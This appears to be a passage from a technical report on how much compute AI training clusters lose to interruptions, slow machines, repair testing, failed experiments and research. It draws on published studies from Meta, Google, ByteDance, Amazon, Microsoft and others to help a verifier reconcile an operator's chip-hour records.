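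Google's figures show how much the result can depend on the definition. *Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, attributes the rise from 85 to 97 percent to faster recovery. Google could restore a failed part of the run from copies in other machines' memory instead of from checkpoints in storage. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares that 97 percent with 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained at a larger scale.

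But the 93 percent includes work that Google did not keep. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, and about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. Excluding those steps, as Reflection's definition would, gives a goodput of about 89 percent.

Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Google divided the chips into groups called slices, and when a slice failed, the run continued on the others after a pause of tens of seconds. Without this method, each interruption would have lasted ten minutes or more. The run kept about 97 percent of its normal speed while a slice was recovering. Overall, it lost 6.6 percent of its time, half to the pauses and half to rare cases where the method failed.

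Such a run makes job records harder to use. If the record lists every chip the run reserved, it includes failed slices even while technicians are testing them, so a verifier might count the tests as training. To prevent this, the operator would need to log when each slice leaves and rejoins the run.

### What stops a run

Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 unexpected interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip job. Hardware caused 78 percent of them.

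| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-bandwidth memory in the AI chips | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between chips | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty computation in the AI chips | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
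| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other and unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

The cause of an interruption affects how long it lasts and what evidence it leaves. A memory fault usually produces an error message that identifies the chip, so software can replace the server quickly. A communication timeout occurs after thousands of chips have been waiting, and its cause may be a network fault, a bug or a single stuck program. The 37 numerical errors came from seven servers, but finding the causes took between several hours and several days. An operator with few interruptions could therefore still have a lot of unexplained activity if their causes were this slow to find.

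A verifier could also use Meta's classification to check an operator's account, by asking for the same table each month and comparing it with repair tickets and orders for spare parts. If the operator reported a surge in memory faults but replaced almost no chips, it would need to explain why.

### The Beam run

Reflection spent 21.9 days pretraining Beam, and about 16.9 of those days went to steps that survived in the final model, a goodput of 77.0 percent. Excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work raises the goodput to about 83 percent.

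The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. The average loss per recovery can be derived from Reflection's totals:

(21.9 × 0.23 − 1.7) days ÷ 103 = 0.032 days, or about 47 minutes

Reflection's median time from an interruption to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Detection, shutdown and rescheduling took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training program took 4.2. Repeated steps and outages much longer than the median account for the remaining 37 minutes or so. If all 37 minutes were spent repeating steps, the checkpoints would have been about 74 minutes apart.

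Long outages probably explain part of it. Power problems made Reflection's entire fleet unusable several times. When network cards failed, a bug in the communication software kept the error from ending the job, so the job hung until another timer stopped it. Login credentials expired mid-run and crashed the run, and the shared file system slowed down or became unreachable several times.

The 37 minutes probably add little to the residual, however they divide. Job records cover the repeated steps. The chips are off during a power failure, and during a long hang they draw little power while the job record stays open. The exception would be unrecorded tests that staff run during a long outage.

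Reflection relaunched the run for its final 20 percent of steps with all the fixes it had accumulated, including adjusted alert thresholds and checkpoint frequency and better detection of hardware faults. Goodput rose from 73.2 percent before the relaunch to 92.3 percent in the last 3.4 days. Some of the earlier loss may have been time when the cluster did other work, but the change is still large for the same model within one month. An allowance based on the first weeks would have been far too large by the end. In the next stage of training, on longer texts, goodput fell to 81.3 percent over 69 hours, then rose to 86.1 percent over a run of about a day.

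Goodput also leaves out the slow return to full speed after a restart, because it counts slow steps as productive if their progress is kept. The slowdown lowered Beam's average MFU to 18 percent, from 21 percent at full speed. If that average applies to the steps that were kept, the 16.9 days of training would have taken 14.5 days at full speed, so slow steps account for another 2.4 days of lost time. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it returned to full speed.

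| Use of the 21.9 days | Days | Job records |
|---|---:|---|
| Surviving steps, at full speed | 14.5 | Yes |
| Extra time for surviving steps because of slow running | 2.4 | Yes |
| Interruptions and repeated steps | 3.3 | Partly |
| Other uses of the cluster | 1.7 | Yes, if the other work used the scheduler |

These figures are derived, except for the 1.7 days. They suggest that restarts contribute little to the residual even in a troubled run. Ordinary restarts took about 0.7 days, or 3 percent of the run (103 recoveries at the median of 9.7 minutes each), and the chips were probably near idle for most of the restart time.

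### Why larger runs lose more

A run on more servers fails more often. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours on average, and that for jobs above 32 chips, the time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to the number of chips. They project a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 chips and every 14 minutes on 131,072.

In their formula, the share of time lost to restarts grows in proportion to the number of servers. The share lost to rollback and checkpointing grows only with the square root of that number, because the operator can save more often as failures become more frequent. If the run at 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days grew from 2,048 to 8,192 servers, its ETTR would fall from 95 to 87 percent, and restarts would cause about half of the loss, up from a third.

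Restarts also get slower in practice, as Meta's reconnection times show. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 productive minutes in every 18, or 44 percent. Meta did not measure this figure over a full training run. The real figure could be lower because the calculation leaves out repeated steps and checkpointing.

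The estimate also depends heavily on the failure rate. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips is 6.4 failures per 1,000 server-days, nearly three times the 2.3 that Meta measured on its 32,000-chip job. At Meta's rate, the run would fail every 50 minutes, and a 10-minute restart would leave 80 percent of the time for training. A larger cluster may well have a higher failure rate per server, because its chips span several buildings and depend on more network equipment. Even so, the 44 percent figure is better treated as a warning about ordinary training at that scale than as a typical result.

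Meta's fault-tolerant method divides the run into several copies of the model, each on thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only the copy that contains it restarts. The others keep training, and the restarted copy gets the current state of the model from them when it rejoins. In a test on about 98,000 chips, this cut the time that the whole run stalled from 10 minutes to 3. Stalling for 3 minutes in every 18 would leave 83 percent of the time for training. Meta's figure is 80 percent, possibly because it also subtracts the work that the missing copy would have done.

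Google DeepMind researchers modeled still larger runs in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). With 150,000 chips, goodput was 72 percent if every failure stopped the run, 88 percent if the run could continue on fewer chips, and 99 percent if 16 parts of the run trained independently and periodically combined their results. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18, 40 and 86 percent. The researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year, more than three times the rate on Meta's larger research cluster.

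Because of these methods, size alone is not a reliable basis for estimating losses. A 100,000-chip run could lose more than half its time or only a few percent, depending on the software. The methods also change the meter readings, because a failure now idles a few thousand chips while the rest keep training. The verifier would have to match records to individual servers to detect the failure.

### Why failure rates change

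The failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster averaged 6.5 per 1,000 server-days over 11 months, but its 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. Kokolis and colleagues trace the changes to several causes. In late 2023, most failures came from a bug in the chips' driver software, which Meta later fixed. In early summer 2024, bad network links on a handful of servers raised the rate on both research clusters.

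Some of the variation came from better detection. In spring 2024, Meta added a check for problems with the connections between servers and file storage, and started taking servers that failed the check out of service. These problems then became one of the main recorded causes of failure. Kokolis and colleagues say that new checks often raise the apparent failure rate because they reveal problems that were probably there before. An operator that improves its monitoring may therefore report more failures even if its hardware is no worse.

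A few bad machines can have a large effect. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 73 days of training on 63 servers in South Korea. Over 224 training sessions, three servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which staff excluded a server from a session, so replacing them might have changed the cluster's record considerably. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, PCIe faults rose from negligible levels in an earlier version of the system, partly because of a firmware bug in solid-state drives. Faulty computation in the chips fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated bad chips more aggressively.

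The rate of failures and restarts also depends on the workload. Meta replaced chips about three times as often on its larger research cluster as on the smaller one, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may be the reason. ByteDance trained two models on a 9,600-chip cluster, and the incidents it resolved work out to about 1.6 per 1,000 server-days for the first model and 3.5 for the second. The second was a mixture-of-experts model, which needed more custom software and so had more code rollbacks and manual restarts.

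In the example with 2,048 servers, an increase from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days would lower the ETTR from 95 to 79 percent. Restarts alone would grow from 1.7 to about 12 percent of the chip-hours. A single published average is therefore a poor basis for judging one month at one data center. The operator should report its interruptions by cause every month, along with the date of each new health check, so that the verifier can tell whether failures increased or a new check detected more of them.

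## Estimate compute spent finding, testing and repairing faulty machines

A training run can restart on other servers within minutes of a failure, but the faulty server may take days to return to service. Meanwhile, staff try to reproduce the fault, repair the machine and run its chips at full load to check the repair. They do much of this outside the scheduler, so this compute is more likely than the restart's to end up in the residual. The total depends on how many servers they test and for how long. Both tend to increase when a fault does not stop the job, because no error message points to a particular machine.

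### Hangs

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hang at ByteDance that began when one chip became defective. Every chip in the job stopped at almost the same moment, no machine reported an error, and a timer ended the job ten minutes later. Engineers ran various standard tests but could not reproduce the fault until they had trained GPT-2, a very small early language model, on several machines for more than six hours.

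The hang and the search for its cause would look quite different to a verifier. If the job had used 1,024 chips, the ten-minute wait would have used 171 chip-hours, all at low power and within the job record. Six hours of test training on eight servers would use 384 chip-hours at full power, perhaps with no job record. Because the test is itself a training run, it would also be hard to distinguish from undeclared training.

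Better diagnosis reduces the need for such tests. ByteDance uses a tool that tracks each chip's progress in exchanging data with the others. It detected problems within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases and identified the responsible chips within 20 seconds in 60 percent. Meta's tool works out which chips are waiting for which others, then traces the chain back to the chips causing the delay. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. It identified the responsible server in 97.8 percent of them and a small group that included that server in the rest. The test jobs used only hundreds of chips, so the tool may do less well on real faults in much larger runs.

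### Slow machines

A faulty server can also keep running at reduced speed. The other chips wait for it at every training step, so one slow machine, called a straggler, can slow the whole job.

*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes of slowdowns at Amazon. A chip at 77°C ran at 1.38 gigahertz, compared with 1.93 for one at 50°C. In another case, a network card failed and the communication software sent its data through a neighboring chip's card instead. Nothing reported a hardware failure, but each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Some servers drew 10 to 15 percent less power than the cluster average and did less work, although their utilization counters looked normal. A verifier's power meters could therefore help confirm an operator's claim that a server was slow.

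*From Detection to Recovery*, the study of a South Korean cluster, cites a finding that stragglers waste 10.4 percent of chip-hours. The figure comes from Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*. They studied 3,079 language-model training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 chips. From recorded timings, they simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all taken the same time:

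Share of chip-hours wasted = 1 − (time without stragglers ÷ actual time)

Across all the jobs this came to 10.4 percent, and stragglers slowed 42.5 percent of the jobs by at least 10 percent.

Little of the loss came from faulty machines. Lin and colleagues count any chip that finishes late as a straggler, even if it is late only because it had more work. Problem machines explained more than half of the slowdown in 1.7 percent of the jobs with stragglers. Uneven division of the work was a much more common cause. Many jobs split the model's layers into stages that ran on different chips, and the last stage had an extra calculation. That stage explained most of the slowdown in 39.3 percent of jobs. Another 21.4 percent were slow probably because some chips had received longer texts than others.

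Another common cause was garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory. If chips pause at different moments, all of them wait for each pause. When training Beam, Reflection avoided this by running garbage collection on every chip at once, every 50 steps.

Jobs slowed by problem machines, however, took 3.04 times as long as they should have, which wasted two thirds of their chip-hours. The average job with stragglers took 1.28 times as long as it should have, which wasted 22 percent.

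Hardware may cause more of the loss at other companies than at ByteDance. ByteDance already ran health checks and had plenty of network capacity, so Lin and colleagues would have seen fewer hardware stragglers there than at a less careful company. *From Detection to Recovery* also cites a study by Wu and colleagues, in which slow machines or links affected 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by 35 percent on average. At Amazon, average MFU was 5 percent with only conventional hardware tests and 17 percent after Liu and colleagues added continuous monitoring and more demanding tests. Some of that improvement may have had other causes, since they also found that better processor settings alone could speed up training by up to 15 percent.

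Stragglers add almost nothing to the residual if the verifier accepts job records, because a slow job keeps its chips and its record stays open even if the problem lasts for hours. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns from network congestion and says that hardware faults can last much longer. If the verifier calculates chip-hours from an assumed MFU, the whole loss looks unexplained unless the assumed MFU allows for it. An estimate based on job records should therefore leave out the 10.4 percent and include only the testing done after staff remove a suspected server.

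Operators do not always immediately remove a machine they suspect is faulty. Amazon leaves a suspected server in the job if training is no slower. If the job slows by around 10 percent, staff wait for the next checkpoint before acting, and at 20 percent or more they restart the job at once with a replacement. Two operators with equally slow machines could therefore test very different numbers of them.

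### Silent data corruption

Lasting faults in a chip can cause silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes these faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak components that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these faults appear only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so a server can pass a test and still give wrong results in training.

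Tyagi and colleagues cite six interruptions from silent data corruption during Llama 3's 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. In 7,664 training runs with simulated chip defects, they found that models usually tolerated rare errors, though more frequent errors in critical parts of the chip could ruin the training. Operators may never notice the rare errors or test the machines that cause them, so the true number of faults could be higher than these counts.

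Searching for these machines can take a lot of compute. Seven servers caused the 37 numerical interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip job, about five each, so some of them evidently kept interrupting it for a while before anyone identified them. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

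Meta also developed a more systematic test. Training does not normally give identical results each time, partly because the software may use different methods for the same calculation. Salpekar and colleagues removed this variation by fixing the data for every step and forcing each operation to give the same output for the same input. They could then do the same short training run separately on many servers and compare the checkpoints. If one server's checkpoint differed from the rest, that server had probably made an error. The errors are occasional, so a single run may miss them.

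These runs would look suspicious to a verifier because they do real training, draw close to training power, and save checkpoints. But each run stays inside one server and sends very little data to other machines, whereas a large training run exchanges data between machines in every step. A verifier could therefore use network sensors to tell the two apart.

The compute used depends mainly on how many servers the operator suspects. Testing one server for three days uses 576 chip-hours. If staff did not know which server was faulty and tested all 2,048 in a cluster for a day, they would use 393,216 chip-hours, or 3.3 percent of the cluster's capacity for a 30-day month. An operator would probably do this only if wrong results were threatening an expensive run.

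### Repeated faults on a 504-chip cluster

*From Detection to Recovery*, published by Lablup in 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of what happens to servers suspected of being faulty. It covers a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, that Lablup's software managed. Sixty of the servers trained a language model, and three were spares.

Over 55 days Lablup recorded 17 failure events, or 4.9 per 1,000 server-days, within the range Meta has reported. A closer look at the same period found 21 failures of individual servers. Thirteen were hardware faults in the chips, four were slowdowns and four had no known cause. Only ten of the 21 produced an error code that showed which server had failed and when, so staff had to identify the other 11 in other ways. They had no tool that measured the speed of each step, so they found slow servers by noticing that some training sessions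 ran slower than others.

Lablup's software could automatically restart a failed job after about ten minutes. In 73 days of logs, Lablup found 12 chains of these retries, with 73 attempts in all.

| Outcome | Chains |
|---|---:|
| Training resumed after one or more retries | 4 |
| The first attempt trained, but every retry failed | 3 |
| Every attempt failed before training began | 5 |

Three of the four successful chains needed only one retry. At the other extreme, a job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. Lablup says most of the unsuccessful chains had software or network faults that a restart could not fix. In one long outage, staff had replaced hardware but not renewed the licenses for the chips, so the job could not get the 60 servers it needed and kept failing for hours.

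A third of the automatic retry chains succeeded, compared with 12.5 percent of the sessions that staff started by hand (13 of 104). This comparison is biased toward automatic retries, since a chain has several chances to succeed and a manual session has one. Median downtime was 1.9 hours for automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for manual ones, but only four recoveries were automatic.

Lablup puts the time lost to the unsuccessful chains at about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7 percent of total training time. These figures are consistent only if the 35 hours are elapsed time, because the training runs lasted 1,294 hours in total and 35 is 2.7 percent of that. Each failed attempt would then have lasted roughly half an hour, about as long as the job usually took to load its data and checkpoint. The job ran on 480 chips, so the unsuccessful chains probably used around 16,800 chip-hours. Little of this would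 reach the residual, because each attempt leaves a session record and the chips do little computing while a job loads.

The study also shows that job records can account for chips that are doing nothing. Staff kept suspected servers out of the 60-server sessions by starting a small session on each one, so the scheduler had to choose other machines. For the three servers behind more than half of the exclusions, these small sessions took up 69, 97 and 100 percent of the time the servers were missing from the 60-server sessions. On the server with the 69 percent figure, the small sessions totaled 793 hours, or 6,344 chip-hours.

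If the small session was empty, those hours could cancel out unrecorded activity elsewhere when only totals are compared. Comparing each server's record with its power readings would prevent this. It would also reveal an operator running something else on a server it claimed to have set aside as faulty.

The 60-server sessions ran about 96.6 percent of the time, so everything outside them, including tests, repairs, spare servers and the gaps between sessions, took up at most 8 percent of the cluster's chip-hours (1 − 0.966 × 60/63). The share of active chip-hours must have been smaller, because some of those chips were idle or broken.

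### Tests before a server returns

At Reflection, software continuously checks the machines without disturbing their jobs, takes unhealthy ones out of service and attempts a repair. The repair can be as simple as a reboot, or staff may have to send the server back to the vendor. Every repaired server must then pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours, which stresses the AI chips, the ordinary processor and the connections between them to check that the server can carry a full training load. Every server in a new cluster has to pass the same test.

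Amazon's tests take 1 to 2 hours. They measure how fast each chip computes under sustained load and how quickly the chips in a server exchange data, then pair the server with another to check the network. Liu and colleagues developed them because conventional tests missed slow machines. Burn-in programs mostly check that a chip calculates correctly. Standard communication tests last only a few seconds and can pass even if the software is routing around a broken link. The two-server test found most of the network problems that tests on four or eight servers found, but it occupies a second machine, which doubles the chip-hours for that part.

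Operators also test many healthy servers. Liu and colleagues report that their detection system wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 78 of 1,000 faulty ones. At those error rates, a round of checks on 2,048 servers, 20 of them slow, would flag about 18 of the slow servers and 250 healthy ones. Testing all the flagged servers for two hours would use about 4,300 chip-hours, or 1.1 percent of the cluster's capacity for that day. Amazon might run such a round rarely, but healthy servers could still make up most of the servers it tests. A verifier should therefore expect many tests without a matching repair ticket.

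The number of tests also depends on what triggers them. Amazon tests a server after a repair or a sign of trouble, and replaces it if it needs attention three times in a week. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced AI chips where Microsoft runs either a quick or a comprehensive test on servers before the scheduler assigns them to a job. This follows the approach of SuperBench, an earlier Microsoft system for finding weak servers before they interrupt a job.

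Testing before every job could use far more compute than testing after every repair. A run on 2,048 servers with 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days restarts 4.7 times a day. If the operator spent ten minutes testing all the servers before each restart, the tests would take 47 minutes a day, or 3.3 percent of capacity. An estimate should not add this to the time lost to restarts, because that time usually includes health checks. But the chips would be active for much more of each restart than if they had waited idle. Testing only the replacement servers would avoid nearly all of this testing.

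Spare servers let a run continue while staff test the faulty ones. Microsoft's users held back about 3.4 percent of the cluster as a reserve, Lablup's three spares were 4.8 percent of its servers, and Reflection's figure was 11 percent. Idle spares add nothing to active chip-hours, and job records should cover any lower-priority jobs they run. Staff might use spares for tests or debugging without recording it, but the size of the reserve limits how much of this they can do at once.

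Planned maintenance is similar. Staff usually have to stop a server's jobs to replace a part or update its firmware, the software built into the hardware. The chips are idle or off for most of that time, so the maintenance itself uses little metered compute. The tests afterwards may use more, especially if a firmware update affects the whole cluster and the operator retests every server.

### Routine repairs and new clusters

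The share of a cluster's capacity that goes to testing is:

Share = (servers tested per day ÷ servers in the cluster) × (hours per test ÷ 24)

The next table applies this to a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight chips each, which has about 11.8 million available chip-hours over 30 days. Ten returned servers a day is 4.9 per 1,000, the same as Lablup's failure rate. The table assumes the chips are active throughout each test.

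| Activity in the month | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing ten returned servers a day for 2.5 hours each | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Testing ten returned servers a day for 24 hours each | 57,600 | 0.5% |
| One 2.5-hour test of every server | 40,960 | 0.35% |
| One 48-hour burn-in of every server | 786,432 | 6.7% |

Routine repair tests are almost negligible. Even if the operator recorded none of them, they would add 200 chip-hours a day, or about eight chips running around the clock. Making each test almost ten times as long would raise the total to only half a percent.

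A 48-hour burn-in of the whole cluster uses 131 times as much compute as a month of routine tests, but the 48 hours is an assumption, because operators rarely publish how long they test a new cluster. Reflection's reported 2 to 2.5 hours per server would use about 0.35 percent of a month's compute, although Reflection also tests whole racks of its newest machines. An operator with an unfamiliar type of chip might well test for longer, to expose weak components that fail early.

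Microsoft's experience suggests that new hardware can need much more testing than established hardware. When its cluster had just over 1,600 chips, it averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. At eight chips per server, that is about 27 per 1,000 server-days, four times the average on Meta's larger research cluster. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, before training began, which suggests some servers were already faulty when the jobs started.

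*SIGMA* reports how the cluster changed over its first five months.

| Month in 2025 | Chip-hours available | Chip-hours in effective use | Average time to validate a server | Longest large job before a failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 86% | 12% | 28.8 hours | 24 hours |
| April | 96% | 85% | 15.3 hours | 37 hours |
| May | 97% | 86% | 17.2 hours | 26 hours |
| June | 99% | 95% | 10.0 hours | 56 hours |
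| July | 98% | 94% | 4.2 hours | 80 hours |

If every disruption in March had sent one server for validation, and its chips had been active for the full 28.8 hours, the tests would have used about 3 percent of the cluster's capacity. At July's 4.2 hours, tests for the same number of disruptions would have used less than 0.5 percent. Both are upper estimates. The validation times assume that a replacement server was immediately available, and they are elapsed times, so they may include time spent waiting for a test to start.

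In March, when the figure was 12 percent, most of the cluster was probably idle rather than being tested or repaired. The chips were available for 86 percent of the hours, but jobs seem to have held them for only 13 percent, perhaps because Microsoft had only just launched the platform and few people were using it. A verifier that started from available chip-hours would find most of the cluster unexplained in March and very little of it in July.

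Better software contributed to the improvement, as did older hardware. Over the same months, Microsoft automated its fault detection and repairs, and the share of hardware failures handled without human help rose from 43 to 98 percent. A second cluster of the same chips might start with fewer problems, because the operator would already have the software and know the common faults. The age of the chip model and the operator's experience with it therefore matter as well as the age of the building.

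For an established cluster, an estimate can treat repair tests as a small fixed allowance, unless the operator has had to search widely for silent data corruption. A new cluster needs a separate estimate based on how many servers arrived and how long the operator tested them. The share of testing that records explain also matters much more for a new cluster. If records explained 90 percent of a 48-hour burn-in, 0.67 percent of the month's capacity would remain unexplained, which is 13 times what routine repair tests would leave unexplained if none were recorded.

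The length of the accounting period changes the result too. A 48-hour burn-in uses 0.55 percent of capacity over a year, but 29 percent over the first week. Clusters also grow in stages. If an operator added 205 servers to an existing 2,048 and tested the new ones for 48 hours, the burn-in would use about 0.6 percent of the enlarged cluster's capacity that month, roughly 12 times the usual amount for repair tests. The verifier would need the delivery dates to know that the increase was legitimate.

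## Estimate compute used by failed experiments, debugging and profiling

Failures, restarts and repairs interrupt work that the operator has already described. Developers also use a great deal of compute to plan large runs, by testing ideas on smaller models, finding bugs and measuring the speed of their programs. This research compute is harder to explain than one long training run, even when the scheduler has recorded all of it.

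Beam's pretraining restarted about a hundred times in 21.9 days, but it had a single purpose throughout, so a verifier can examine the program and then check the rest of the run against it. The larger of Meta's two research clusters would have received about 158,000 jobs in the same time, at the average of 7,200 a day that Kokolis and colleagues report. A verifier would need the code, settings and data for each job to find out what it computed, and the researcher may since have changed or deleted them.

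A job record may contain little information about the job. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers 1.4 million jobs on a cluster of A100 and H100 chips, treats jobs with "model" or "train" in their names as probably related to machine learning. A verifier could hardly rely on these names, because the operator chooses them.

The amount of unexplained compute therefore depends on whether the verifier accepts any job record as an explanation or also wants evidence of what the job did.

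### How jobs end

Kokolis and colleagues give the outcomes of jobs on Meta's larger cluster.

| Outcome | Share of jobs |
|---|---:|
| Completed | 60% |
| Failed, because the program ended with an error | 24% |
| Preempted, meaning the scheduler stopped it for a more important job | 10% |
| Requeued | 2% |
| Reached its time limit | 0.6% |
| Ran out of memory | 0.1% |
| Stopped by a faulty server | 0.1% |

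The remaining 3 percent or so were probably jobs that users cancelled.

A job's outcome does not show how much compute it wasted. A failed job may have crashed in its first minute because of a typo, or after three days of training that left usable checkpoints. A job with a wrong setting can complete normally and produce results that nobody keeps.

Hardware causes few of the failures. It affected only 0.2 percent of jobs on Meta's cluster. In *Story of Two GPUs*, about 25 percent of jobs (some 366,000) were unsuccessful over two and a half years. Of these, 4,322 (1.2 percent) failed within 20 seconds after a GPU error. The causes of the other failures presumably include bugs, cancellations and faults elsewhere in the cluster. An operator with very reliable chips could still have thousands of failed experiments.

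Shares of jobs can also differ greatly from shares of chip-hours. Over 90 percent of the jobs on Meta's cluster were smaller than one server, but they used less than 10 percent of the GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more chips used over 66 percent. Hardware failures affected 0.2 percent of jobs but 18.7 percent of the running time, because they mostly hit large jobs.

At 83 percent utilization, 16,000 chips supply about 319,000 chip-hours a day. These figures imply that the small jobs used roughly 5 chip-hours or less each on average, and the larger ones nearly 400 or more. If all the failed jobs were small and of average length, they would have used less than 3 percent of the GPU time. If they included every large job, they would have used more than 90 percent. The 24 percent figure alone is therefore almost no help in estimating how much compute failed experiments used.

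Studies that measure outcomes by chip time suggest that jobs that never complete can use most of it. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that cancelled jobs took up 73.5 percent of allocated chip time on a cluster that a single organization used to develop a Japanese medical language model. Much of that work may still have been useful, since researchers often stop a training run once it has trained for long enough or stopped improving. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jobs that eventually complete use only about 20 to 50 percent of resources.

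Older studies found similar patterns. *SAKURAONE* cites a 2019 study by Jeon and colleagues, which reported that small jobs were the most numerous on Microsoft's clusters but large jobs used most of the compute. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a median GPU utilization of about 52 percent in an analysis of Microsoft's clusters. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling* cites about two infrastructure failures a day during language-model development at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The low utilization suggests that many reserved chip-hours are never metered as active, but neither it nor the failure rate shows how many experiments researchers abandoned.

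Published goodput figures also do not measure the compute used by failed experiments. Runtime goodput, as Wongpanich and colleagues define it, would count an abandoned experiment as productive as long as it had saved its checkpoints.

One faulty job can also leave hundreds of incomplete records. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-chip job on Meta's clusters that crashed and restarted 35 times. To make room for it, the scheduler stopped other jobs 548 times, affecting over 7,000 chips. If those jobs saved checkpoints hourly, each would have lost about half an hour of work, for a total of about 3,500 chip-hours. The job records would cover the lost work, but a verifier that treated each stopped job as suspicious would have to investigate hundreds of cases.

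### Interactive sessions

In an interactive session, a researcher reserves chips and types commands, often for hours. They might load a model, run it on a few examples, change a line of code and try again. The scheduler records which chips were reserved and when, but the program it started may be just a command line or a notebook. Unless other software logs the commands, nobody can later tell what the chips computed.

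An interactive session might hold eight chips for ten hours but use them for only two, so just 16 of its 80 reserved chip-hours would be active. *SAKURAONE* found that small jobs spent most of their time at low utilization, while large ones kept their chips busy. Interactive sessions could therefore add a lot to the surplus that arises when a verifier counts reserved hours as used.

A low power cutoff would instead count idle chips as active. The L40S chip that Lei and colleagues measured drew 110 watts with an inactive program loaded, so a forgotten notebook session would exceed a cutoff of 100 watts. If 200 researchers each left a session open on one such chip for 14 hours overnight, they would add 2,800 active chip-hours a day. On a cluster like Meta's, that is about 0.9 percent of daily use.

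Job sizes put a rough limit on the compute used for this work. More than 40 percent of the jobs on Meta's larger cluster used a single chip for development or for evaluating a model, and interactive sessions rarely need more than one server. All jobs smaller than a server used at most 10 percent of that cluster's GPU time, so interactive sessions probably used well under 10 percent. Sessions that span several servers, which engineers might need to debug a large training program, would raise the figure.

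### Final runs and other research

Published spending figures suggest that most research and development (R&D) compute is not used for the training runs behind released models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending by category. Press reports put training at $3 billion, serving models at $1.8 billion, and research at $1 billion, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, which makes $2 billion spent in 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D.

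It then estimated the cost of each released model's final training run, leaving out the smaller "derisking" runs that prepare for it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the result with the compute spending that two Chinese developers disclosed when they listed their shares.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
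|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the developers never released, among other things.

The shares are uncertain. For most models, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost from the number of operations, an assumed MFU and an assumed price per chip-hour. One video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training compute. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out chips it owns, so its true share may be lower. But final runs would still be a minority even if the estimates had large errors.

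Denain and Wu warn that spending differs from operations performed, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is more convenient for a verifier that counts chip-hours, since developers rent chips by the hour. But it still overstates active chip-hours, because rented chips sit idle between experiments.

If serving costs are included, final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, other research 66 percent and serving 26 percent. At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI gives as a typical price, the other research would amount to about 2.3 billion chip-hours, or more than 250,000 chips running all year. If 1 percent of those chip-hours had no usable record, the unrecorded 23 million could supply about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations at an MFU of 40 percent, roughly ten times what Beam's pretraining needed.

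Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

This complicates verification. Honest developers also train models they never release, so an undeclared training project would look like ordinary research. An operator could describe a forbidden run as a failed experiment, and the job records would still be accurate about the chips and hours used.

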